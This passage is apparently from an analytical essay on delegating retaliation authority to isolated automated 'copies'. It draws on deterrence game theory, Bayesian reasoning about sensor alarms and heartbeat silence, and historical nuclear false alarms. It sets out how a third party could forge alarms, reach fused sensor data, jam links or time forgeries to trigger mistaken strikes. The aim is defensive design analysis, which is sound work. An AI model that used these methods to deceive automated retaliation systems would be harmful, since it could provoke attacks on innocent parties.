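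Suppose m is 2, h is 10, and k is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20. These numbers are invented, but the results follow from Baliga and Sjöström's formulas. With no extremist, a leader is hawkish if k is below about 3.3, which happens 17% of the time, and both leaders are hawkish about 3% of the time. The extremist sends his provocation only when his home leader's k is between about 3.4 and 6. A leader in this range would otherwise be dovish, but turns hawkish once he expects the foreign leader to do so. The foreign leader understands what the provocation reveals, and after a provocation he is hawkish half the time. Overall, the chance that both are hawkish rises to between 9% and 10%.

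The provocation in this example does damage even though everybody reasons correctly. Even the extremist's silence does a little damage, because it rules out some of the leaders who would have been peaceful. But the model also has an equilibrium, a set of choices that no player would change on his own, in which both leaders ignore the extremist. It therefore shows only that provocation can work among rational leaders.

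When m is larger than h, a leader who expects a hawkish opponent backs down instead. A provocateur therefore has no influence, but a pacifist does. The pacifist's peace rally makes the foreign leader more hawkish and the home leader more dovish.

Unlike this extremist, C wants both sides to be hawkish. It would send the provocation whatever the home leader's cost, so the message would carry no information and the leaders would have no reason to react. This is an inference that extends the argument Baliga and Sjöström use to show that a pacifist has no influence when h is larger than m. If everyone knows that C wants a war, talk alone will not start one, so C has to hide who it is or fabricate evidence.

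An isolated copy may lack this protection, because a fixed rule makes it retaliate as soon as the evidence satisfies its trigger. The closest case in the model is a leader who gains popularity by reacting to a provocation. Without that reward, the two leaders have some reason to reconsider, because the provocation has revealed that the home leader prefers peace. Even then, they would find it hard to agree, because each gains by making the other dovish, whatever he intends to do himself. If the reward exceeds h − m and some further conditions hold, ignoring the extremist is no longer an equilibrium, and no peaceful agreement between the leaders would last. In the example, a reward of 9 is enough.

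A copy ordered to answer every provocation resembles a leader with an enormous reward. The result therefore still holds, and C can rely on it more, if C can produce something the copy counts as a provocation, which a public speech would not be.

Baliga and Sjöström also consider an extremist who does not know his home leader's cost. A provocation is more likely to benefit him when tensions are already high. When tensions are low, it may make the foreign leader hawkish but leave the home leader dovish, the opposite of what the extremist wanted. C would face less of this risk if it had studied the copy's rule.

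### Retaliation when the culprit is uncertain

Both of these models leave out the question of whom to blame. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) analyses a game with one defender and several potential attackers. At most one of them gets an opportunity to attack, and that one decides whether to take it. The defender then sees some evidence and chooses whom to retaliate against, if anyone. It benefits from hitting the guilty party and is worse off if it hits an innocent one, so it retaliates only when it is confident enough about who attacked.

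Misleading evidence can cause a defender to see an attack that never happened, miss one that did, or blame the wrong party. The third mistake has happened even though no one had forged evidence. In 1998 the US Department of Defense traced intrusions into its networks to Abu Dhabi, initially blamed Iraq and sent a strike team. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

The game has only one equilibrium, in which the attackers embolden each other without communicating. If one becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after every attack and suspects the others less, so the others attack more. If the defender blamed one attacker for everything, the rest could attack without facing retaliation. A's copies come close to that extreme because they have authority to strike only B. C therefore faces no retaliation from the copies themselves, and d is just the chance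 that people in A or B later discover that C was responsible.

Better detection can make this defender worse at deterrence. In Baliga and colleagues' main example, Iran is the defender, Israel and Saudi Arabia are the potential attackers, and Iran retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks, and the rest look Israeli. Saudi attacks are equally likely to go unnoticed, to look Israeli or to look Saudi. Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%, and Iran retaliates against whichever country the evidence suggests.

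Then Iran learns to detect the Israeli attacks that it used to miss, but they look Saudi. The consequences follow in steps:

- At the old rates of attack, an attack that looks Saudi now has only a 38% chance of being Saudi, so Iran stops retaliating after such attacks.
- Saudi Arabia has nothing left to fear and attacks at every opportunity.
- More of the attacks that look Israeli are now Saudi, and Iran's confidence about those falls to 62%. It stops retaliating after them too.
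- Israel also attacks at every opportunity, and Iran never retaliates.

In a second example, North Korea is the only attacker. The United States learns to recognise a piece of code that only North Korea uses, but finds it in only a quarter of North Korean attacks. When the code is missing, the remaining evidence looks more like a false alarm than before, so the United States retaliates less often. North Korea's attack rate rises from 25% to 33%. Other improvements always help, such as reducing false alarms, or detecting more attacks without ever misidentifying the attacker in the newly detected cases.

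Both examples depend on the defender becoming less willing to retaliate. A copy with orders to retaliate after seeing specified evidence would still do so, so better detection would not weaken deterrence in this way. The same problem arises if A instead orders the copy to estimate the probability that B is guilty and retaliate when it exceeds some threshold.

Baliga and colleagues also study a defender that can commit in advance to how it will respond. They mention delegated authority as a practical example, noting that in 2018 the United States let the head of its Cyber Command make many decisions on cyber retaliation with minimal consultation. In their model, commitment always helps the defender, and every attacker attacks less than before, or at least no more. But the best orders do not make retaliation more likely in every case. In one example, the defender responds to strong evidence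 75% of the time instead of 50%, and stops responding to weak evidence. The weak evidence was equally likely with or without an attack, so responding to it had deterred nobody. This supports giving a copy fixed orders, as long as they require strong evidence for retaliation.

### Adding a third party that wants retaliation

These results assume that no attacker gains when the defender hits somebody else, which leaves out C's whole motive. In the model, an attacker compares its direct benefit from an attack with the added risk of retaliation against itself. C gets no direct benefit, but it gains G if A hits B. Adding this gain to the model gives the same condition as at the start of this section. C has reason to attack when s × G exceeds c + d × L, where d now covers exposure of any kind.

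With that change, greater willingness to retaliate no longer discourages every attacker, as Baliga and colleagues prove it does in their model. For C, greater willingness raises both s and d. With G at 100 and L at 400, it discourages C only if d rises by more than a quarter as much as s. If s goes up by ten points and d by one, C's expected gain rises by 10 and its expected loss by only 4. When the retaliator is a copy that can strike only B, greater willingness raises s and may not raise d. A full model would also have to let A anticipate this when it writes the orders, so this calculation shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

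The paper does cover false flags, but its attacker only wants to escape blame. It tends to imitate countries that are more aggressive, or whose attacks are easier to detect and identify, because evidence against them is more convincing. By this reasoning, the more clearly A regards B as its main enemy, the easier it is for a third party to pass off its attack on A as B's. American officials said that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics.

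A defender that knows this will give less weight to evidence against the obvious suspect. Baliga and colleagues suggest this is one reason the United States has been reluctant to retaliate for cyberattacks traced to China. A can order a copy to do the same, but after the links fail the copy will keep giving the evidence the same weight, even if imitating B has since become much more common or easier.

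C's gain also depends on how B responds. Baliga and colleagues remark that mistaken blame could spread a conflict from one country to another, but could also contain it, since a victim that cannot tell who attacked may not retaliate. If A's copy blacks out B's cities and leaves no clear trace, B might not retaliate. C would then have risked exposure for a single strike, and G would be much smaller than C had hoped.

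## Forged signs of attack

Whether C benefits from its plan depends heavily on s, the chance that a forgery makes one of A's copies strike B. That chance depends on what evidence the copy requires before it acts and how much of that evidence C can fake.

### What two alarms are worth

A copy that receives an alarm has to work out how likely a real attack is. Bayes' rule gives the answer most simply in terms of odds:

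odds of attack after the alarm = odds before × (chance of the alarm if B attacked ÷ chance of the alarm if B did not)

Suppose the odds that B attacks in any given week are 1 to 10,000. The copy has two sensors, each of which detects 95% of attacks and gives a false alarm in one week out of 1,000. If one sensor goes off and the copy hasn't yet checked the other, the odds of an attack rise by a factor of 0.95 ÷ 0.001, or 950. They are then about 1 to 10, so B probably hasn't attacked. If the other sensor goes off too, and its false alarms are independent of the first's, the odds rise by another factor of 950, to about 90 to 1. The copy can then be 99% confident that B has attacked.

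Now suppose C can set off both sensors together and has a 1 in 2,000 chance of doing so in a given week. The chance of two accidental false alarms in the same week is one in a million, so C now causes almost every false pair. The pair of alarms multiplies the odds by about 1,800 instead of 902,500, and the copy's confidence falls to 15%.

A might respond by adding a third sensor, just as accurate as the others. Whether this helps depends on whether C can reach it.

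| What the copy receives | Chance if B attacked | Chance if B did not | Confidence in an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two alarms, no forger | 0.90 | 0.000001 | 99% |
| Two alarms, C can reach both sensors | 0.90 | 0.0005 | 15% |
| Three alarms, C can reach all three sensors | 0.86 | 0.0005 | 15% |
| Three alarms, C can reach only two of the sensors | 0.86 | 0.0000005 | 99% |
| Two alarms from sensors C can reach, silence from one it cannot | 0.045 | 0.0005 | 1% |

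Even if A added a hundred more sensors within C's reach, the copy's confidence would never exceed one in six. C can set them all off, so the chance that they all go off without an attack remains at least 1 in 2,000. Protection against a forger therefore depends on which sensors it can reach together. C can reach two sensors on different continents together if it controls a computer that handles data from both.

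These numbers are invented, and the copy's confidence depends heavily on the weekly chance of a forgery by C. If that chance were 1 in 200,000, two alarms would give the copy 94% confidence instead of 15%. A can measure how often its sensors fail by running them for years, but it has no similar way to measure how often C will attempt a forgery.

### Four false alarms

The four most famous false alarms of a nuclear attack show what people checked when their indicators were wrong, though none of the alarms is known to have been forged.

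On 9 November 1979, warning screens at NORAD (the joint US and Canadian air defence command), Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed 1,400 Soviet missiles on their way, according to the National Security Archive. Software that simulated a Soviet attack for testing NORAD's computers had somehow got into the live system. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The defence secretary, Harold Brown, explained in a memo to President Carter, included in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*, that some sensor data went straight to the other command centres without passing through NORAD's computer, so officers there noticed within a minute that the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no attack. Brown wrote that it took under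 six minutes to reach a final decision that the alarm was false, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), admitted that investigators could not reproduce the failure. They never established whether a person or a computer had caused it.

Test data entered the live system twice more the following March. In one case, an operator in Australia set a switch to the wrong position. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) credits the quick recovery to the 72 hours' notice that all participants had received of the test and the voice line they shared.

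A broken chip caused the false alarms of June 1980. NORAD constantly sent a filler message to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. Hart and Goldwater (1980) reported to the Senate, in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, that this message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly turned some of the zeros into 2s. Early on 3 June, the screen at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines.

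Officers soon concluded that the data was false because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and different command posts had different numbers on their screens. One display showed 220 missiles as having already landed. But ending the alert took much longer. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction from declassified records, reports that the incident lasted 33 minutes, although NORAD had declared all clear after three minutes. On 6 June, NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault, and the false missiles reappeared. Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft again and took 17 minutes to end the alert.

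During one of these alarms, the president's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told by telephone in the middle of the night that 2,200 missiles were coming. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. In the version told by Robert Gates, later head of the CIA, Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when his assistant rang again to say that other warning systems had not detected any launches.

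In the 1983 case, a natural effect fooled the sensor itself. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, a Soviet satellite watching American missile fields signalled one launch, then four more. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that clouds over a base in Montana had reflected sunlight into the satellite, at a time of year when sun, missile field and satellite lined up. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who had to validate such warnings, reasoned that nobody starts a war with just five missiles, and took no action. He also distrusted the new satellites, and Physics Today notes that ground radar showed nothing unusual, though it would not have picked up real missiles until minutes later. The satellites were meant to give Soviet leaders perhaps 30 minutes to decide, instead of the 15 that radar alone allowed.

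Sources disagree about how dangerous this was. Chatham House argues that the alarm could very easily have led to nuclear retaliation. But Russian experts cited by Forden and colleagues say their country's doctrine requires detecting a massive attack before retaliating, and five missiles would not have qualified.

On 25 January 1995, Russian radars picked up a research rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched to study the northern lights. Its upper stages matched the speed and height of an American Trident missile. It was flying away from Russia, but it crossed the path that missiles from the United States would take to Moscow, so it could have been a weapon meant to blind the radars before a larger attack. Norway and the United States had given notice of the launch, but The Watch reports that the notice never reached the right Russian authorities. The alert went up to President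 Boris Yeltsin. Forden and colleagues infer that satellites reassured his advisers by showing no launches from the American missile fields. Even so, the Russians reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert. According to Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020), a former CIA official called this the most dangerous moment of the missile age, while other sources say that officials in Moscow quickly recognised the mistake.

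### Which checks would survive isolation

An isolated copy would lose some of the checks that worked in these cases and keep others in a weaker form.

| Check | When it helped | What an isolated copy could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Reading sensors directly, without the central computer | 1979, June 1980 | Only with sensors connected to its own site |
| Comparing data with other command posts | June 1980 | Nothing |
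| Consulting a different kind of sensor | 1983, 1995 | Only if it has one within reach |
| Knowing that a test is under way | March 1980 | Only if A scheduled the test before contact failed |
| Asking whether the attack makes sense | June 1980, 1983 | Apply whatever rule A gave it |
| Waiting to see what happens | 1995 | Wait until its deadline |

Petrov's reasoning would be the easiest to write into a copy's instructions, but it would also be easy to defeat. If C learns that the copy ignores attacks by five missiles, C can forge an attack by 500. Ignoring small attacks can also be a mistake. In 1995 a single suspected missile caused alarm because it might have been meant to blind the radars, and a copy that ignored small attacks would have ignored a real attack of that kind.

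People do not always use the checks they have. In June 1980, officers at Strategic Air Command could see on a separate display that the sensors had detected nothing, but they still gave the faulty numbers a lot of weight. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* attributes this to their checklists, which assumed that the Soviet Union could attack at any minute and had no entry for equipment that nobody trusted. A copy with the same instructions would presumably do no better. A could improve the instructions by adding a third verdict to "attack" and "no attack", "unreliable evidence", which would require the copy to do nothing until the evidence improves.

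A could also copy NORAD's repair to its filler message, a heartbeat that could accidentally turn into an attack warning because both had the same format. NORAD later changed the message to describe only the state of the line. A's hourly heartbeats should likewise have no field for reporting an attack.

### Dual phenomenology

To guard against this problem, the American warning system follows a rule called dual phenomenology, which requires two physically different kinds of sensor to agree before anyone treats a missile attack as confirmed. Satellites detect the infrared light from a burning rocket motor. Radars then track the missile as a solid object, whether or not its motor is still burning. The rule helps rule out false alarms from sunlight on clouds, which can look like hot exhaust but produces no radar track, and from radar echoes off the moon, which has no hot exhaust. Hart and Goldwater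 called the rule a fundamental design feature of the system, and US Strategic Command still uses it to set the level of threat, according to an instruction described by the Nautilus Institute.

The rule takes time to apply because radar confirms a launch only after the missile has risen above the horizon, minutes after satellites see it. A missile from a nearby submarine leaves little time for this. Forden and colleagues calculated in 2000 that Trident missiles from the Atlantic could destroy Moscow less than ten minutes after radar detected them. Missiles from the Pacific could arrive without warning, because Russia had neither radar nor satellites covering that route. Its remaining satellites could watch the American missile fields for at most 17 hours a day. A more recent article in Washington Monthly says that Russia still lacks reliable confirmation from both satellites and radar.

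Dual phenomenology also protects only the sensors. C does not need to imitate a rocket's heat and its radar echo if it can alter the data where the two streams meet. The Jamestown Foundation warns that in China, interest in fusing data from different types of sensor, and optimism that AI can tell real alarms from false ones, could undermine the practice. An officer can notice when two separate displays disagree, but may not see the disagreement if a program has already combined their data into a single estimate. A copy should therefore receive each sensor's data by a separate route, not just a summary.

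Nor can either kind of sensor show who fired a real missile from the open sea, which was Kahn's worry.

For an isolated copy, nuclear explosions are a better indicator than either. Apart from the 220 on one screen in 1980, all four alarms concerned missiles that had supposedly been launched but had not yet landed. Governments that might launch before impact need such warnings. A copy that is only allowed to retaliate can wait for explosions, which American satellites also look for, as War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* describes. Soviet designers seem to have reached the same conclusion. According to the National Security Archive, the conditions for Perimeter included nuclear detonations as well as lost contact with the leadership. A copy wired directly to its own seismometer and radiation detectors would not have reacted to any of the four false alarms. To deceive it, C would have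 to tamper with the instruments or set off a nuclear weapon.

The protection disappears if the trigger includes cyberattacks. A power failure caused by malicious software produces no infrared signature or radar echo, and most of the evidence about it is data that an intruder could have altered. In the example, A's copies retaliate by cyberattack, and A would probably want them to respond to one as well. Their evidence would then be much weaker than any the nuclear powers have relied on.

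### Why accident rates say little about deception

American records from the time suggest that accidental false alarms rarely escalated far. From January 1979 to June 1980, NORAD and the other command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings, and 147 more about detections that might have been threats to North America. Only four cases went up to the next level, and none reached the top level, which would have brought in the president. Computers or communications equipment also sent false information perhaps two or three times a year, though nobody kept records of this before June 1980.

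A forged attack could succeed where these accidental alarms failed, because C can prepare for the checks. The numbers on the screens in June 1980 changed at random and differed from place to place, which showed that the alarm was false. A competent forger would make them agree. The 1979 alarm was more like a forgery, because engineers had written its data to resemble a Soviet attack. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, points out that it looked unmistakably like an all-out attack, and that its appearance at several centres made a local fault seem unlikely. Comparing screens would have made the officers more confident that the attack was real. They discovered the error because the simulation had not reached the satellites and radars.

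Repairs made after an accident may not help much against forgery either. The Soviet Union apparently responded to the 1983 alarm by assigning another satellite to watch the missile fields from a very different angle, so that sunlight could not dazzle both. But if C has broken into the ground station that receives data from both satellites, it can falsify all of it. NORAD added error-checking codes to its messages, which reveal when a fault has garbled them, but anyone who writes a false message can calculate the correct code for it. Some repairs work against both accidents and forgery. NORAD also installed a display of what it was sending to the other command posts, and an operator watching it would notice an outgoing attack warning whether a faulty chip or an intruder had produced it.

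A long quiet period is weak evidence too. In the example with two sensors, A would need about 6,000 weeks, or 115 years, without a forgery before it could be 95% confident that the weekly chance was below 1 in 2,000. That assumes the chance stays constant, but C would wait for a favourable moment. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have been more dangerous if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension. C could time a forgery to coincide with such events, which an accident would do only by chance.

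Messmer (2025) observes in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that little data from nuclear crises exists for training a model, so an AI system may misread signals in a crisis even if it performs well in peacetime. A's figure for the copy's false alarms would come from peacetime, so it may not hold in a crisis. SIPRI also warns that attacks on AI models could cause errors in threat assessment.

C's forgery could succeed even if A's copies detected it. *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) describes a false-flag cyber operation against a state's nuclear command system that the victim mistakes for a rival's preparation for a first strike. If one of A's copies finds that someone has tampered with its sensors, it learns that its alarms are unreliable, but also that someone is interfering with A's ability to retaliate, and B has the most obvious reason to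 do that. A should tell its copies in advance that tampering is not evidence against B in particular.

### The cost of expecting forgery

If A's copies distrusted nearly everything, they would be very hard to deceive, but they would miss real attacks. How confident a copy should be before it strikes depends on how A weighs the two mistakes. If A thinks striking an innocent B is nine times as bad as leaving a real attack unanswered, a copy should strike only when it is more than 90% confident that B has attacked. When C is present, alarms from the two sensors it can reach justify only 15% confidence, so the copy should never strike on those alarms alone.

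The table compares four rules a copy could follow, using the same invented numbers as before. C can reach the two exposed sensors but not the "protected" one.

| The copy retaliates if alarms come from | Chance that it answers a real attack | Chance of a false trigger in a week | Confidence when triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either exposed sensor | 99.8% | 1 in 400 | 4% |
| Both exposed sensors | 90% | 1 in 2,000 | 15% |
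| Both exposed sensors and the protected one | 86% | 1 in 2 million | 99% |
| The protected sensor and either exposed one | 95% | 1 in 400,000 | 97% |

Among the first three rules, those with fewer false triggers miss more attacks. But the last rule answers more real attacks than "both exposed sensors" and produces 1/200 as many false triggers, because it always requires one source of evidence that C cannot tamper with.

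If B knows that the copy will not act without the protected sensor, B will try to destroy or jam that sensor before attacking. If B could do so in 30% of attacks, the chance that the copy retaliates would fall from 95% to 66%. That would still deter B in the earlier example where the copies could do 200 in damage, but not in the one where they could do only 125. A second protected sensor in another place would help if the copy needed a warning from only one of the two, but A would then have to keep both beyond C's reach. A could also have the copy treat the loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, but C could cause such a loss much more easily than it could fake a convincing radar track.

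An easier method for B is to make forgeries seem common. Senators Hart and Goldwater raised this possibility after June 1980. They wrote that the controllers had handled the false data well, but asked whether they could have dealt with a real attack that followed a stream of erroneous data introduced into the system. B might stage a few clumsy forgeries that look like the work of a third party, wait for A to make its copies more sceptical, and then attack. Each forgery that A catches gives A a good reason to raise its estimate of how often forgeries occur. In the example, raising the weekly chance of a forgery from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 200 would reduce the copy's confidence after two exposed alarms from 15% to 2%. Its confidence after three alarms, with one from the protected sensor, would only fall from 99% to 95%, so a copy that depends on evidence a forger can't reach is also less likely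 to dismiss a real attack after a run of forgeries.

B does not have to be certain of retaliation to hold back. American officials accepted this when they debated whether to launch missiles on warning of an attack. William Odom of the White House staff argued in 1979 that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to launch on, according to the National Security Archive. Under a policy statement quoted in the National Security Archive (2019), Soviet planners were nevertheless to remain strongly uncertain about how the United States would respond.

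A could do something similar by announcing that its copies exist and what they can do to B, while keeping secret which sensors they use and how much confidence they require. This would keep B from knowing which sensors to destroy and C from knowing which to forge. A would have to protect the secret from espionage for as long as the copies were in service, and it could not change the rule for a copy that had already lost contact.

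## Cut communications mistaken for an attack

The other half of the copies' trigger is silence from A, which C can cause without forging anything. A broken cable, a jammed radio link and a destroyed capital all look the same to a copy at the far end, because in each case no heartbeat arrives. A can sign its heartbeats to prevent forgery, but signatures don't show why the heartbeats stopped.

Silence is probably also the easiest evidence to fake. C can stop the heartbeats if it can reach the link anywhere along its length, even without understanding what the link carries. Faking a radar alarm would require C to know what a real attack looks like and how the sensor reports it.

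American planners deliberately treated silence from their warning systems as possible evidence of an attack. In the 1960s the United States relied on the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), a few huge radars facing north. In *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975) conceded that an enemy could deceive these radars, black them out or attack them, but added that the United States could treat any such event as a possible sign of attack. An enemy that blinded the radars might therefore lose the advantage of surprise. This works against an attacker that wants surprise, but it doesn't deter a third party trying to cause an alarm.

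### One relay station and a circling bomber

At about 5 a.m. on 24 November 1961, lights at Strategic Air Command's headquarters near Omaha showed that something was wrong with the BMEWS early-warning radars. Officers tried to call the air defence headquarters in Colorado Springs and found the lines dead. They knew that the Soviet Union might well begin an attack by destroying the radars. General Thomas Power ordered every bomber on alert to move to the runway and prepare to take off.

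*4-Minute Nightmare* (Fryklund, 1962), the newspaper story that revealed the incident, reports that contact returned after slightly more than four minutes. The backup lines had all passed through a single place, where the trouble occurred. The Pentagon would not disclose the exact cause. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, relying mainly on Scott Sagan's research, blames an overheated motor at a relay station in Colorado. Its account wrongly includes the British radar at Fylingdales among those cut off. Wainstein and colleagues date the start of operations there to January 1964, and only the radars at Thule in Greenland and Clear in Alaska were working in 1961.

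Power had to decide whether an attack had occurred or several supposedly separate lines had failed at once, and both seemed very unlikely. Invented numbers show why the shared relay station mattered. If three independent lines are each down for one hour in 1,000, all three will be down together for about one hour in 114,000 years. If they share a station that is down for one hour in 10,000, they will all be down together for nearly an hour every year. Anyone who believes the lines are independent will mistake a routine fault for an attack.

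The Air Force also kept a nuclear-armed B-52 bomber circling above Thule to watch the base and its radar. The Nuclear Information Project's *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland* calls this mission Hard Head. During the 1961 failure, headquarters could still reach a B-52 near Thule by radio because that link did not pass through Colorado. The crew contacted the radar station and reported that nobody had attacked it.

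The bomber was there to help distinguish a fault from an attack, but an accident on board could have produced every sign of an attack. On 21 January 1968, the B-52 on this mission caught fire and crashed on the ice about seven miles from the base. The conventional explosives in its bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. NORAD had three sources of information about Thule: direct radio, radio relayed by the bomber, and a detector of nuclear explosions. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation points out that a nuclear explosion, which the bombs' design could not rule out, would have cut both radio links and set off the detector.

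### A signal sent before destruction

The detector at Thule belonged to the Bomb Alarm System, which the Air Force bought to find out whether a place had gone silent because a nuclear weapon had hit it. *Atomic Bomb Alarm*, from the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, describes sensors on poles and buildings around some 100 bases and cities. Each sensor contained photocells that reacted only to the flash of a nuclear explosion, and sent its warning before the blast arrived. The museum dates the system's service from 1961, but according to a NORAD history, it became operational on 1 September 1962, after tests in August.

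Displays at the command posts showed green if a sensor was working, yellow if it was broken or out of contact, and red if it had detected a flash. A cut line therefore produced yellow, and only a signal from the sensor could produce red. This solves much of the problem for a defender worried about C, because C would have to forge a message instead of just blocking one.

In November 1965 a power failure blacked out much of the north-eastern United States. Every bomb alarm in the area should have turned yellow, but two in different cities turned red because of errors in their circuits. This made it look as if nuclear explosions had caused the blackout, and the command centre of the Office of Emergency Planning, a civilian agency, went on full alert, though the armed forces apparently did not. A rule that allowed retaliation only when communications were lost and there was also evidence of an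 attack would have given no protection, because the power failure had produced both.

The system also depended on commercial telephone and telegraph lines. If the Soviet Union had cut those lines before attacking, the displays would have shown yellow throughout. A could give its important sites similar alarms and tell its copies to ignore silence unless a red signal had come first. C could then gain nothing by cutting a link, but B could suppress retaliation by cutting the links before it attacked.

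### Fifty silent missiles

More recent equipment has had the same trouble. On 23 October 2010, crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost normal contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles, one-ninth of the American land-based force. Five underground control centres regularly sent each missile a query about its condition. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the queries fell out of sync and clogged the network, like 50 people talking at once on one walkie-talkie channel. The crews took about 45 minutes to isolate the problem and moved control of all 50 missiles to one centre.

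The Air Force sent troops to inspect the sites, and they found no damage or sign of sabotage (Pessin, 2010, *US Investigates Nuclear Missile Incident*). Investigators suspected a faulty circuit board of a type that had also failed at two other control centres in the late 1990s. Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010) described a power failure, but the Air Force's spokesman denied any outright loss of power or communications. The Air Force also said it could have launched the missiles throughout the incident.

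Losing contact with a single missile was fairly common. John Noonan, a former launch officer at the base, told a panel that he had seen it three or four times in 300 day-long shifts, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. If he was watching the usual ten missiles, each one lost contact about once every two to three years. At that rate, 50 would almost never lose contact together by coincidence, so the crews could reasonably suspect either a shared fault or hostile action. They determined which it was by examining the equipment and sending people to look.

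An isolated copy can't send anyone to check what happened. The Warren failure was also less dangerous because people lost contact with weapons that do nothing without an order. If the missiles had been fail-deadly, set to launch after losing contact for long enough, the same circuit board could have started 50 countdowns to launch. The status checks at Warren also clogged the network, so A can't assume that more frequent heartbeats will always make its copies safer.

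### How long to wait for a heartbeat

A heartbeat rule for one of A's copies could work as follows:

1. A sends a signed heartbeat every hour.
2. The copy checks each one and resets its clock to zero.
3. If a heartbeat is missing, the clock keeps running and the copy tries its other links.
4. If the clock reaches the deadline, the copy records that it has lost contact.
5. It retaliates only if it also has signs that B attacked. If a heartbeat arrives before it acts, its authority lapses.

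The deadline should be long enough for A to repair most ordinary faults. Suppose outages last two hours on average and follow an exponential distribution, which means that an outage is equally likely to end in the next minute however long it has already lasted. The chance that one lasts longer than t hours is then

e^(−t/2)

The chance that an outage lasts longer than twelve hours is e^(−6), or about 0.25%, so a twelve-hour wait filters out all but about one outage in 400. With ten outages a year, a link would stay silent for more than twelve hours about once in 40 years. A 24-hour wait would let through only about one outage in 160,000.

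These figures apply only to accidents. The table tracks 10,000 periods of silence, of which C's jamming causes ten and A's destruction causes one. It assumes C can keep the link down for as long as it likes. All the numbers are invented.

| Hours of silence | Ordinary outages still continuing | Jamming by C | A destroyed | Chance that A is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,989 | 10 | 1 | 0.01% |
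| 6 | 497 | 10 | 1 | 0.2% |
| 12 | 25 | 10 | 1 | 2.8% |
| 24 | 0.06 | 10 | 1 | 9.0% |
| 48 | Almost none | 10 | 1 | 9.1% |

Without C, 24 hours of silence would justify 94% confidence that A had been destroyed. With C, waiting still rules out ordinary outages, but jamming remains ten times as likely as destruction because both would produce the same silence. By Bayes' rule, the copy's confidence that A has been destroyed can therefore never rise above one in eleven.

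The exponential distribution is also optimistic, because real links have many short faults and occasional long ones, such as a damaged undersea cable. If one outage in 100 were of the long kind, lasting three days on average, the share of outages longer than twelve hours would rise from 0.25% to 1.1%, and the share longer than 24 hours would rise more than a thousandfold, to 0.7%. Even with no jammer, 24 hours of silence would then justify only about 1.4% confidence that A was gone. A therefore has to know how often its links have long outages, which is hard to measure because they are rare.

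The more reliable a communication link is, the more an unexplained silence looks like an attack. In the late 1950s, as much as 98% of what NORAD received from the Arctic radar chain called the DEW Line was garbled, according to Wainstein and colleagues, so nobody could have inferred much from a missing report. If A builds links that almost never fail, C's jamming becomes more convincing unless A has told the copy to expect it.

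Waiting does help if A can fight back against the jammer, because only a living owner repairs its links. If A ends half of all jamming in every twelve-hour period, only 0.6 of the ten cases in the table would remain after 48 hours. The copy could then be about 62% confident that A was gone, which is still far too low for retaliation on silence alone. A longer deadline also raises C's chance of exposure, because C must keep every link down at once, and A's searchers can locate a jammer by its continuous transmissions.

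### What the two generals problem proves

Acknowledgements can help A avoid the problem only within a limit set by a standard result in computer science, the two generals problem. The copy would confirm each heartbeat, A would confirm the confirmation, and so on until each had established the other's status.

Two generals camp on opposite hills with an enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, and either loses if he attacks alone. They can communicate only by messengers, any of whom the enemy may capture. The generals want a procedure that meets three conditions:

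- Whatever happens to the messengers, either both attack or neither does.
- If no message arrives, neither attacks.
- In at least one case, for instance when every message arrives, both attack.

No fixed procedure can meet all three conditions. Suppose one does, and consider the case where both generals attack after the fewest deliveries. At least one message must have arrived. Now suppose the enemy captures the last messenger who got through, and everyone sent after him. The general who sent him sees the same things as before, so he still attacks. By the first condition, the other must attack too. But this attack took one delivery fewer than the minimum, which is a contradiction.

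The result rules out only guaranteed agreement. A single timestamped heartbeat can still prove that A existed when it was sent. If messengers are lost at random, sending many makes disagreement very unlikely. Even if an enemy chooses which messengers to capture, the generals can hold the chance of disagreement to about 1 in 100, though never to zero, by randomly choosing a secret stopping point among 100 rounds of messages.

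A cannot ensure that it promises B that a copy has stood down whenever, and only when, this is true. It can avoid making a false promise by waiting for the copy's acknowledgement, provided the copy then stays stood down. If C blocks the acknowledgement, A will keep warning B about a copy that is already harmless, which is an unpleasant mistake but much better than a false promise. If C blocks the order to stand down, the copy keeps its authority, and no exchange of messages will fix that.

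### Perimeter's three conditions

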